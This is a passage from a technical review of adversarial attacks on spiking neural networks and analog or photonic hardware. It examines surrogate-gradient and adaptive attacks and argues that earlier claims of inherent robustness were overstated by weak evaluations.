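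The white-box attacks through spikes in these studies generally reused the surrogate from training. A surrogate that works well for training a network may work poorly for attacking it, and Liang and colleagues listed the surrogate's shape among the open questions. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked a HIRE-SNN network on CIFAR-100 with several surrogates at a budget of 0.031, and the success rate ranged from 26.2% to 95.9%. This finding changes little for HIRE-SNN, because Kundu and colleagues' own attack had already reduced accuracy on that dataset to 7.5%. It matters much more for results like the 91% on MNIST, which came from an attack with a single surrogate on a network that had not been trained to resist attacks.

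## Stronger attacks on spiking networks, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 researchers have designed surrogate gradients specifically for attacking spiking networks, and attacks that can follow these gradients for hundreds of steps. At the usual perturbation budget, spiking networks with neither adversarial training nor random input keep almost no accuracy under these attacks. Adversarially trained spiking networks keep much less accuracy than earlier tests suggested.

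### The shape of the surrogate

A surrogate turns the distance d between a neuron's potential and its threshold into a slope, so its shape determines how much each neuron contributes to the attacker's gradient. Xu and colleagues compared seven shapes, including these two:

arctan: 1 / (1 + π²d²)

fast sigmoid: 1 / (1 + (1 + d)²)

The arctan gives a neuron at its threshold 11 times the slope of a neuron at a distance of 1, while the fast sigmoid gives it only 2.5 times the slope. Neurons far from their thresholds are unlikely to change their output under a tiny perturbation, but with the fast sigmoid they still contribute heavily to the gradient.

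Xu and colleagues left the forward pass unchanged and replaced only the surrogate. They attacked with Auto-PGD (APGD), the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, at a budget of 0.031. The table gives the success rate on images that each undefended network had classified correctly.

| Attack success rate (%) | VGG-16 trained on spikes, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 converted, CIFAR-10 | Spiking ResNet-18, ImageNet |
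|---|---|---|---|
| Arctan | 94.6 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9 | 93.5 | 99.9 |
| Sigmoid | 78.8 | 41.7 | 99.9 |
| Rectangle | 75.1 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6 | 21.8 | 100.0 |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4 | 83.5 | 99.9 |

The spike-trained VGG-16 had 89.2% clean accuracy, so at the same budget its robust accuracy was about 74% against the attack using the fast sigmoid surrogate and 5% against the one using the arctan. No surrogate was best everywhere. The piecewise exponential was among the worst on CIFAR-10 but did better than all the others on ImageNet at the smallest budget (0.0062).

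After adversarial training, attack success still depended on the surrogate. One spiking ResNet-18, adversarially trained with extra images from a diffusion model, had 66.8% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 44% with the least effective surrogate and 29% with the most effective.

### Transfer between kinds of network

Xu and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples transfer between spiking networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each pair of models, they ran four attacks and recorded the highest success rate. Examples built on spiking networks fooled vision transformers at most 10.1% of the time. Converted spiking networks were far more vulnerable to examples built on the networks they resemble. Examples built on an ordinary ResNet-20 fooled a converted spiking ResNet 99.1% of the time, but fooled a ResNet trained directly on spikes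 only 15.2% of the time.

The 15.2% transfer rate is little evidence of robustness, since the best white-box attack on the same spiking network succeeded 92.0% of the time. Attacks can also transfer poorly to non-spiking networks. Examples built on a much larger convolutional network with a different training history fooled an ordinary VGG-16 only 6.1% of the time.

In one case, transferred adversarial examples succeeded more often than white-box attacks, a sign of gradient masking. White-box attacks on a converted VGG-16 succeeded at most 60.1% of the time, while examples transferred from an ordinary VGG-16 succeeded 98.1% of the time. The white-box figure is probably too low, because the same surrogate reached 94.1% on a network of this type in the earlier test.

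Adversarial images transfer poorly between spiking and ordinary networks, which makes it hard for an attacker to fool both with one image. Xu and colleagues' Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack addresses this by blending the gradients of all the target models and adjusting the weights of the blend at every step. For the spiking models, it tries several surrogate gradients at each step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On pairs of a spiking network and a vision transformer, it was up to 91.4% more effective than conventional attacks. Running a spiking network beside an ordinary one therefore protects less than the low transfer rates suggest.

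### Ensembles of surrogates

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, ran each attack several times with different surrogates and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded. The surrogates included piecewise linear, exponential and rectangular functions of several widths and heights, the straight-through estimator, and the gradient of a network with ReLU units in place of the spiking neurons.

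Özdenizci and Legenstein's main target was SNN-RAT, then the leading method for training robust spiking networks. It combines adversarial training with a penalty that limits how much each layer can amplify a perturbation. Its originally reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.16% under seven-step PGD at 8/255. They reproduced that figure with the training surrogate, but the ensemble attack lowered it to 13.47%. Accuracy fell to 9.45% with 40 steps and to 7.69% with a version of APGD that targeted each wrong class in turn.

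They then proposed their own method, which starts from an adversarially trained ordinary network, converts it to a spiking one, and fine-tunes its weights and firing thresholds on adversarial examples. The best CIFAR-10 version had 16.11% accuracy under the targeted attack, about twice that of SNN-RAT, and slightly higher clean accuracy. The ordinary network it came from had 27.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the conversion seems to have lost robustness. Without adversarial training of the ordinary network, the same fine-tuning gave 0.74% accuracy under 20-step PGD, so nearly all the robustness at this budget came from the original network's training.

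The Square attack gave the opposite ranking. Within 5,000 queries, it reduced one converted network to 50.2% accuracy and SNN-RAT to 46.3%, and beyond 1,000 queries the ordinary network was less accurate than the converted one. Özdenizci and Legenstein took this as evidence that their converted network was more robust to black-box attacks. But the targeted white-box attack had reduced the same network to 9.19%, so the Square attack had missed most of the adversarial examples. A spiking network's scores change in jumps, which can hide the small improvements the attack searches for, much as rounded scores did in the 8-bit networks.

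### Differentiating through firing rates

An ordinary surrogate attack sends the gradient back through every layer and every time step, and errors can build up along both routes. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, removed the route through time. They first tested whether spike timing carried information by randomly shuffling the order of each neuron's output spikes, which keeps the number of spikes but destroys their timing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point in every directly trained network and rose slightly in a converted one. On CIFAR10-DVS, which consists of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures, it fell from 77.0% to 75.4%.

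Since the spike counts carried nearly all the information, Bu and colleagues treated each neuron as an ordinary unit that turns an average input current into a firing rate. A neuron without leak fires at the rate I/θ under a constant current I, up to one spike per step. Real currents vary over time, so the measured rates scatter around this line, and a slope of zero above θ would discard many useful neurons. The attack therefore uses a slope of 1/(2θ) for currents between 0 and 2θ, and zero elsewhere. For leaky neurons, it uses a line with slope 0.2 below (1 − λ)θ, where a constant current is too weak to cause a spike, and a different line above that point.

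The table shows results, converted to robust accuracy, for a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. PGD took five steps. "Plain" means that the attack used backpropagation through time with the same surrogate gradient as in training.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM, plain | FGSM, rate | PGD, plain | PGD, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input, no leak | 93.1 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
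| Direct input, λ = 0.9 | 93.0 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Direct input, λ = 0.5 | 91.5 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Poisson input, no leak | 86.7 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 41.7 | 37.2 |

The rate gradient improved the one-step attack, but five steps along either gradient broke all the networks with direct input. Increasing the leak did not protect the networks, contrary to the earlier claim for leaky neurons. Bu and colleagues also compared spiking networks at six levels of leak with an ordinary quantized VGG-11 under FGSM. When the attack used the rate gradient, every spiking network was easier to fool than the ordinary one.

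In the bottom row, Poisson input makes the network random. PGD lowered accuracy less than FGSM with both gradients, which suggests gradient masking. Running the network for twice as many time steps to build the FGSM examples averaged out some of the noise and lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 34.2%.

In *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024) restored some timing information to the attack gradient. They argued that two neurons with the same average current can fire at different rates if their input spikes arrive in a different order, especially with strong leak or few time steps. Their attack, HART, cuts the backward links between time steps and averages the gradient with respect to the potential over all steps. It still applies a surrogate at each step, whose width controls how much timing information the gradient keeps.

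On a VGG-11 trained to resist attacks, PGD reduced accuracy from 89.99% to 19.3% with the plain surrogate gradient, 23.0% with the rate gradient and 14.8% with HART. The rate gradient therefore gave a weaker attack than the plain surrogate on the kind of network where the choice of gradient matters most.

### A sharpness for every neuron

In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) fitted the surrogate to the spread of the membrane potentials, measured over a whole batch of images. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate surrogate to each neuron, time step and image, and kept refitting it during the attack.

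They start from a trade-off. The true derivative of a spike is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. A tall, narrow surrogate is close to that, but gives almost no gradient to neurons away from the threshold. A low, wide one reaches more neurons but misrepresents how they respond. The arctan surrogate, in the form Wang, Zhao and colleagues use, has a sharpness α that sets the balance:

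g(d) = α / (2(1 + (παd/2)²))

To measure how far the gradient has vanished at a distance d, they take the share of the surrogate's total area that lies closer to the threshold than d:

G(d) = (2/π) arctan(παd/2)

G is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far from it. The attacker picks a ceiling A for the average value of G, and each neuron gets the largest sharpness that respects it:

α = ω / (average distance from the threshold), where ω = (2/π) tan(πA/2)

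The rule works because G is concave in d, so the average of G over a neuron's changing distances can't exceed G at its average distance. The formula sets this upper limit to A.

With A = 0.87, ω is about 3.07. A neuron that usually sits 0.1 from its threshold gets a sharpness of 30.7, and one that usually sits 1.0 away gets 3.07. If both had a sharpness of 30.7, the second neuron would pass back a slope of about 0.007 at its usual distance instead of 0.063. If both had 3.07, the first neuron would pass back a slope of 0.23 instead of 0.03 at a distance of 0.5, where it is unlikely to flip and the gradient should be small.

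The attacker cannot know the average distance in advance, because potentials shift as the image changes. The method keeps a running average M of each neuron's distance over the attack's steps, along with a running average D of how much the distance deviates from M, and uses

α = ω / (M + 1.5D)

The second term lowers the sharpness of neurons whose potentials fluctuate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried values of A from 0.82 to 0.90 on each network and reported the best result.

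### A step size for every pixel

Better gradients were not enough, because PGD and APGD still had not converged after hundreds of steps. Ordinary PGD moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. On a spiking network that sign can flip from one step to the next, so much of the movement cancels out. The new step rule, stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD), gives each pixel its own step:

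step = clip(η · m/√v, −η, η)

Here m is a decaying sum of past gradients, v is a decaying sum of their squares, and η is the largest allowed step, which shrinks on APGD's schedule. With the paper's decay rates of 0.5 for m and 0.8 for v, a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign moves about three times as far as one whose gradient has the same size but flips sign at every step. The clipping matters later in the attack, since a version without it, modelled on the training algorithm Adam, beat APGD in short attacks but fell behind it in long ones.

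### What the new attack left

Wang, Zhao and colleagues report attack success rates without defining them, but their figures fit only one definition, the share of all test images that the network gets wrong under attack. The CIFAR-10-DVS rates are all multiples of 0.1%, which fits a count over all 1,000 test images but not over the smaller number that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% minus the success rate.

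They tested a 19-layer spiking residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with four kinds of adversarial training. Each attack ran for 100 steps.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Clean | Plain surrogate, APGD | HART, APGD | New surrogate, APGD | New surrogate, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.69 | 24.62 | 22.78 | 15.94 | 11.56 |
| With a limit on layer stretching | 80.03 | 29.19 | 26.85 | 18.51 | 13.56 |
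| With a sparse-gradient penalty | 77.93 | 39.18 | 34.23 | 26.24 | 23.00 |
| TRADES | 81.06 | 33.73 | 29.37 | 24.09 | 20.44 |

In the first row, the success rate rose from 75.38% to 88.44%, which removed more than half of the remaining robustness. The ordinary adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The difference in architecture is unlikely to explain all of this gap of more than 30 points. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect the training, which uses five to ten steps of PGD with the plain surrogate. A network can learn to resist that attack without resisting better ones, as k-winners-take-all networks did.

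The new attack was most effective against parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and combine the inputs from all time steps through a learned matrix. With SA-PGD, robust accuracy was 21.38% under the plain surrogate and 1.44% under the new one. Under HART, which assumes a conventional neuron, it was 56.57%, so an evaluator who relied on HART would have judged the network far more robust than it was.

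The firing-rate attack and the batch-fitted surrogate did worse than the plain surrogate in these tests. Under APGD, they left the network in the first row with 36.06% and 30.69% accuracy, compared with 24.62% for the plain surrogate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to earlier papers comparing attacks over about ten steps, where a method can win by raising the loss quickly at first. The choice of target network probably matters as much, because both gradients broke the undefended networks almost completely in Bu and colleagues' tests.

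Even the new accuracy figures are too high, because accuracy kept falling slightly after 1,000 steps, and a larger weight on D than the 1.5 in the main tests lowered the 11.56% to 10.70%. A hundred steps on a batch of 256 images took 15.4 seconds, compared with 11.3 with the plain surrogate. Computing time is one likely reason evaluators used short attacks, since each step has to run forward and backward through every time step. *Timestep Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep Level Backpropagation* (2026) cuts that time, which should make longer tests easier.

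Wang, Zhao and colleagues left out networks without adversarial training because attacks using basic surrogate gradients and many steps often fool them on every image. For networks with direct input, this agrees with the results of Bu and colleagues and leaves very little support for the first claims of robustness.

### Poisson input

On a network with random (Poisson) input coding and four time steps, SA-PGD was slightly weaker with the new surrogate, which left 37.16% accuracy, than with HART, which left 36.40%. Both figures are more than three times the 11.56% for the same design with direct input, although the Poisson-coded network's clean accuracy was about seven points lower. Özdenizci and Legenstein also found some robustness in a Poisson-coded network on Tiny-ImageNet. Without adversarial training, it kept 11.88% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255, while a directly coded network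 kept 0.05%.

Some of this robustness may be real, because the noise is large. With four time steps, the firing rate of a pixel of brightness 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the attack budget. But that robustness would come from the noise, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary network trained and tested on equally noisy images. The attacks were also light. Wang, Zhao and colleagues averaged 10 random draws at each of 50 steps, while robust accuracy in other random defences was still falling at 20 draws.

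### Early spikes and early stopping

*Neuromorphic Computing Paradigms Enhance Robustness through Spiking Neural Networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) makes the strongest current claim for spiking networks. Ding, Yu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the network's use of time. Their encoding presents the most important information in the first time steps, and the network answers early, before the effects of a perturbation can accumulate. They add a training method suited to this timing and a mixed encoding that balances robustness against accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 they report up to twice the robustness of ordinary networks.

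The significance of "up to twice" depends on the starting point, since a network that improves from 3% to 6% is still nearly defenceless. The laboratory's summary of the result omits both the attacks used and their budget. The tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues include no network of this kind, so the claim has yet to be confirmed under the strongest available attack.

Stopping early can prevent errors from building up inside the network, but an attacker who alters a still image alters the first time step as well as the last, and can target the output at the stopping time. Encoding pixel values as spike times adds another step without a useful derivative, so an adaptive attack would need BPDA there too.

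Temporal information concentration, an earlier method based on a related idea, trains a network to carry more of its information in the early time steps. Xu and colleagues attacked such a network, which had 92.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using Auto-PGD with seven surrogates. The attack succeeded on every image with six of the surrogates and on 99.7% of images with the seventh. The network did not use Ding and colleagues' encoding or early stopping, so the result does not refute their claim, but it does show that concentrating information in the early time steps does not protect a network by itself.

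### Sparse gradients and guarded thresholds

Another explanation for robustness is that the gradients are sparse. For a small ℓ∞ perturbation, the loss can rise by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. If each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a gradient of 0.01, that sum is 30.7, and at ε = 8/255 the loss can rise by 0.96. If nine in ten of the gradient values are zero, it can rise by only a tenth as much. A training penalty that makes gradients sparse should therefore help, provided the network itself has sparse gradients and not just the surrogate gradient.

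The third row of the table above shows how this method performed under the new attack. The penalty's lead over plain adversarial training was 14.6 points under the plain surrogate and 11.4 under the new attack. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. This is the best-supported gain for a spiking network in these tests, but it comes from training against attacks and is not inherent to spiking networks.

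Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trace the weakness of directly trained networks to neurons whose potentials lie close to the firing threshold. They argue that these neurons, which switch most easily between firing and not firing, set the upper limit on how strong an attack can be. They propose keeping potentials away from the threshold.

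Guarding keeps neurons far from their thresholds, which can help in two ways. A neuron far from its threshold needs a larger push before it flips, which makes the network more robust. It also gets less gradient from a fixed surrogate, which weakens an attack whether or not the network has improved. Distance alone doesn't show that a network is robust, because doubling all of a neuron's weights along with its threshold doubles the distance without changing its spikes. The attack by Wang, Zhao and colleagues would separate the two effects well because it divides by each neuron's usual distance, but it does not appear to have been run on a guarded network.

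Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity*, measure a network's sensitivity at each time step and penalize high sensitivity during training. They propose the measure for estimating robustness without adversarial examples. Such an estimate needs care on spiking networks, because a vanished gradient looks the same as low sensitivity.

### Event cameras

In tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, spiking networks looked most robust on event-camera data. On CIFAR10-DVS, an adversarially trained network had 79.7% clean accuracy, 63.9% under APGD with the plain surrogate, and 50.9% under the new attack. But an ℓ∞ budget fits this data poorly. Bu and colleagues, for example, added perturbations directly to preprocessed frames, while someone who tampers with the camera's output can only add, remove or move whole events.

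In *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2025) attack the event stream itself. They vary the attack's latency at random while building each adversarial example, and use penalties to keep the changes sparse and the result similar to a real recording. On four event-camera datasets, they report higher success rates than earlier attacks.

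Another attack, from 2026, shifts the times of spikes in event-camera data. This leaves the total number of spikes unchanged, so it would not affect a network that only counted them over the whole recording. In the shuffling experiment of Bu and colleagues, random reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR10-DVS by only 1.6 points, but this does not show that most current networks are safe, because an attacker would choose the most harmful order. Networks that rely more on spike timing, as Ding and colleagues recommend, could be more vulnerable.

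## Noise in analog and photonic hardware, 2020 to 2026

Like spiking chips, analog chips are meant to save energy. They compute with electric currents or light, which introduces small errors. Since 2020 several groups have claimed that these errors make a network harder to fool.

### How a crossbar computes

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying vectors by weight matrices. A digital chip has to move the weights from memory to the processor, which costs time and energy. A memory crossbar avoids this by multiplying where the weights are stored. It is a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. The conductance Gᵢⱼ of each resistor represents a weight, and the chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages Vᵢ. Each resistor passes a current of VᵢGᵢⱼ, and the currents in a column add up on the shared wire:

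Iⱼ = Σᵢ Vᵢ Gᵢⱼ

If two rows are held at 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and their cells in one column have conductances of 50 and 100 microsiemens, the column carries 10 + 10 = 20 microamperes. All columns work at the same time, so the grid multiplies the row voltages by a whole matrix in one step.

If the second resistor's target is 100 microsiemens but programming sets it to 110, the column carries 21 microamperes instead of 20. This error, called programming noise, stays the same until the weight is rewritten. Read noise comes from conductances that fluctuate during use, and output noise comes from the circuits that measure the column's current. Both add a new error at every multiplication. Conductances also drift slowly after programming. The resistance of the wires distorts the currents too, by an amount that depends on the inputs and weights but is the same whenever those are the same.

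Developers compensate for hardware noise with hardware-aware training, which adds similar noise to the weights while the network learns. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (*Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, 2020) used a method of this kind to move image classifiers onto analog memory with no appreciable loss of accuracy.

### Simulated crossbars

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated three crossbars whose outputs deviated from the correct values by 7%, 14% and 26% on average. Their simulator modeled wire resistance and similar distortions, so the errors were deterministic functions of the input and weights.

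In the first set of tests, the attacker knew the weights but assumed the network ran on an accurate digital chip. In the second, the attacker had a model of the crossbar and ran PGD with the hardware in the loop. This attack sends each image through the crossbar, records the activations, and computes the gradient as if every multiplication had been exact, which is a form of BPDA. The table shows results for the crossbar with the largest errors.

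| Accuracy (%), PGD at ε = 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, clean | 92.44 | 71.42 | 69.56 |
| Crossbar, clean | 88.34 | 55.48 | 62.50 |
| Digital, under attack | 19.64 | 5.78 | 0.40 |
| Crossbar, attacker ignores the hardware | 54.98 | 28.47 | 10.30 |
| Crossbar, attacker models the hardware | 28.84 | 9.73 | 0.80 |

The crossbar raised accuracy under attack by 35.34 points on CIFAR-10, 22.69 on CIFAR-100 and 9.90 on ImageNet when the attacker ignored the hardware. When the attacker used a model of the hardware, these gains fell to 9.20, 3.95 and 0.40 points, the last of which equals four of the 1,000 ImageNet test images. The attack budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255. At 2/255, the informed attack left the CIFAR-10 network on the crossbar with 1.87% accuracy.

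An attack that ignores the hardware is a transfer attack from the digital network to a distorted copy of it. Roy and colleagues also tested two other defences with attacks that ignored the defence. Rounding the input to 4 bits gave 55.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the crossbar, and stochastic activation pruning gave 64.26%. An adaptive attack had already reduced accuracy with stochastic activation pruning to almost zero, so high accuracy in this test is little evidence of robustness.

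The remaining 9.20 points on CIFAR-10 may also be too high. Roy and colleagues argue that no simple differentiable function describes the crossbar's errors. However, their simulator computes these errors with a two-layer neural network, which an attacker can differentiate. Their attack instead assumed exact multiplication on the backward pass.

An attacker who models the hardware wrongly can do worse than one who ignores it. The crossbar with the smallest errors had 43.45% accuracy when the attacker modelled the crossbar with the largest errors, but 17.56% when the attacker ignored the hardware. An attacker can try both, so the relevant figure is the lower one, which is below the digital network's 19.64%.

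The attacks without access to the weights followed the same pattern. Roy and colleagues trained substitute networks to imitate the target and transferred PGD examples with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The crossbar with the largest errors kept 30.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the substitutes were trained on the digital network's outputs, and 1.27% when they were trained on the crossbar's own outputs.

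The largest apparent gain, 64.50 points, came from the Square attack on CIFAR-10, using images generated against the digital network and tested on the middle crossbar. That attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie just past the digital network's decision boundary, and a small distortion can move them back across it. The gain disappeared when the attacker queried the crossbar itself, although this test allowed only 30 queries per image.

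### Adversarial training on a crossbar

Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, ran adversarially trained networks on two of the same simulated crossbars. They report that these networks lost more clean accuracy than ordinary ones, on average 6.2 points against 3.4 on the smaller crossbar and 10.3 against 6.4 on the larger one. The worst case was a CIFAR-100 network that lost 20.12 points. Measurements inside the networks showed that adversarial training had made the later layers more sensitive to input errors.

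Under PGD, the crossbar generally helped only when the attack budget was larger than the training budget. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 lost 3.16 points of accuracy on the larger crossbar when attacked at 2/255, but gained 11.59 points at 8/255, from 16.20% to 27.79%. A developer who expected attacks at 8/255 would do better to train with a larger budget, since the same network trained at 6/255 had 37.69% accuracy under that attack on a digital chip.

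Tao and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to a digital network, matching the mean and spread of the crossbar's errors in each layer, but this gave only about half the gain. They concluded that crossbars have robust properties that simple noise lacks. A simpler explanation is that the crossbar's errors depend on the input and the weights, so they change the network more systematically and make the attack's gradient less accurate. The study can't show which explanation is right because all of its attacks ignored the hardware.

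### IBM's phase-change memory chip

These results all came from simulations. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues ran the first experiment on a real analog chip in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (preprint November 2024, *Nature Communications* February 2025). The chip has 64 cores and can hold about 4.2 million weights. It stores each weight in four devices made of phase-change material, two for the positive part of the weight and two for the negative part. Each device's conductance depends on how much of its material is crystalline.

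Lammie and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared five platforms.

| Platform | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original network, full precision | 88.42 |
| Network after hardware-aware training, full precision | 87.80 |
| Simulated digital chip, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 86.56 |
| Software model of the analog chip | 84.85 |
| Analog chip | 84.31 |

The last three platforms used the retrained weights. Accuracy on the analog chip was 4.11 points below that of the original network.

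The three attacks were PGD, the Square attack and the one-pixel attack, which uses the output scores to find a few pixels to change. Lammie and colleagues measured the attack success rate on the images each platform had classified correctly. They increased the number of steps and the size of the perturbation together, and stopped when the altered images began to look like another class to a person. The results are therefore curves, with no standard perturbation budget.

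Attacks on each of the first four platforms used that platform to build and test the images. Attacks on the chip used its software model to build them. All three attacks succeeded least often on the chip, and the software model's curves closely matched the chip's. The retrained network resisted attacks better than the original, and the simulated digital chip resisted them better than both.

Lammie and colleagues repeated the comparison in simulation on a classifier for 10,000 plant and animal species and on RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters. Attacks on the simulated analog chip again had the lowest success rates. However, some of the text attacks may have changed the correct answer. In one example, the model had to detect that a character's reply contradicted another sentence. The attack replaced the word "no" in the reply with "mage", and without the "no" the reply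 arguably does not contradict the other sentence.

### Testing the explanation

Lammie and colleagues attribute the protection to the chip's random noise. To find out which kind of noise matters, they simulated networks with a single source of noise, either on the weights or on the outputs of each multiplication. They drew the noise either once, as in programming, or again at each use, and set its strength so that clean accuracy fell by 5 points. Under PGD, noise drawn once protected the network as well as noise drawn at each use. A network with noise drawn once always gives the same answer for the same image, so unpredictability during use can't be the main cause of the protection.

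The paper does not specify whether the simulation kept the same one-time errors when it built the attack images and when it tested them. If it drew new errors for the tests, the attack had to transfer between two slightly different networks, and the protection came from the attacker not knowing the errors of a particular chip. An attacker who measured the chip would remove that protection. If the errors stayed the same, the altered weights themselves must have made the network harder to attack.

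Output noise protected better than weight noise. Lammie and colleagues attribute this to the type of noise, since the effect of weight noise grows with the input while that of output noise doesn't. They conclude that the location of the noise has a negligible influence. But all their weight noise depended on the input and none of their output noise did, so the experiment can't separate the effects of type and location.

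The chip's lower clean accuracy explains a small part of its advantage. For example, an attack might succeed on 4,421 of the 8,842 images that the original network classifies correctly, a success rate of 50%. If the chip adds no robustness but misclassifies 411 of those 4,421 images before any attack, the attack succeeds on 4,010 of the remaining 8,431, and the success rate falls to 47.6%. If the original success rate were 20%, the same effect would lower it by about 4 points. Noise also biases the measure slightly in the other direction, because a noisy chip can classify an image correctly on the first pass and incorrectly on the second without any attack.

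Hardware-aware training explains another part of the advantage, since it lowered the attack success rate even in full precision, where there is no noise. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, likewise found that training for device errors significantly improved robustness, even when the developer knew little about which errors to expect. Isolating the effect of analog noise requires comparing the analog chip with the retrained network on the digital chip. Lammie and colleagues found an advantage in that comparison too, but a smaller one.

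They also do not describe averaging over noise draws. They used the default settings of a standard attack library, and their model of the chip drew new noise for each single-image batch, so PGD followed gradients that were partly random. Averaging had turned the apparent robustness gain from parametric noise injection into a loss. Noise also disturbs the output scores that the Square and one-pixel attacks compare. All three attacks were thus weaker against the analog platforms than against the digital ones.

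### Attacks with the chip in the loop

Lammie and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the chip. The programmed conductances differ from the intended weights, so the attacker first has to estimate them. For each crossbar, they sent in 2,000 random vectors x, recorded the outputs y, and solved for the matrix that best reproduced them:

Ĝ = argmin Σ ‖Gx − y‖

For each step of projected gradient descent (PGD), the researchers ran the image on the chip and stored the input to every layer. They then computed the gradient in software from the stored inputs and the estimated weights, using straight-through estimators for rounding. They used 1,000 test images because the attack is slow. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the conductances drift while the attack runs, so an attacker may need to estimate the weights again.

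This attack fooled the chip more often than images built on the software model did, but it succeeded less often than attacks on the simulated digital chip. Lammie and colleagues concluded that the chip is robust even against an attacker with unrestricted access.

The attack still did not average gradients over the noise, as is needed against random networks. Estimating the weights from 2,000 multiplications averages out much of the read noise, but each PGD step used a single noisy pass through the chip. An attacker could run each image several times and average the gradients, or simulate the noise around the estimated weights and average in software. Until someone runs such an attack, the reported attack success rates on the chip are a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve.

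Lammie and colleagues also argue that adversarial images are specific to one chip and therefore of little use against many chips at once. Their results weaken this argument, because images built on the general software model fooled the real chip about as often as the model.

Even if some of the protection is real, it comes with lower accuracy and may not last. With weight noise alone, the simulated network matched the chip's robustness only when the noise was strong enough to lower clean accuracy by about 5 points. Noise that lowered it by 1 or 2.5 points helped much less. In a simulation of drift, clean accuracy fell from 87.06% to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week, while apparent robustness tended to rise.

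Engineers are working to remove these errors, and Lammie and colleagues expect the robustness to shrink as the errors decrease. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) trains networks to tolerate noise that changes with conditions such as temperature. *ASSERT* (2026) adjusts how diffusion models sample on analog chips so that noise degrades the output less.

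### A secret optical layer

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, used analog hardware in a different way, to hide part of the network from the attacker. Their optical processor shines light through a material that scatters it, and a sensor measures the brightness of the result:

m = |Ux|²

Here x is a list of zeros and ones, and U is a huge random matrix determined by the material, with fixed but unknown entries. This layer comes after the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network. Because the usual gradient cannot be computed through an unknown matrix, the layers below it were trained with a random projection of the output error, a method called direct feedback alignment.

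On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD was 20 to 40 points higher than the ordinary network's, and clean accuracy was about the same. The attacker knew everything except U. This threat model is reasonable if U is as easy to replace as a password. Cappelli and colleagues note that changing the wavelength of the light produces a new matrix. The developer then has to retrain only the classifier.

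The attacks were weak, though. One used the random error projection from training, and the other was a BPDA attack that replaced U with a random matrix containing no information about U. Cappelli and colleagues did not try a stronger attack, in which the attacker computes the optical layer's inputs from the known weights, trains an ordinary layer to reproduce the optical layer's outputs, and follows the ordinary layer's gradient.

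The attacker could also recover U by measurement. For a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, Cappelli and colleagues give recovery times of 72 minutes for a relative error of 32% and 19 hours for 8%. The networks in their PGD tests used only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. By their scaling rule, recovering a matrix of that size would take about 12 seconds for an error of 32% and three minutes for 8%.

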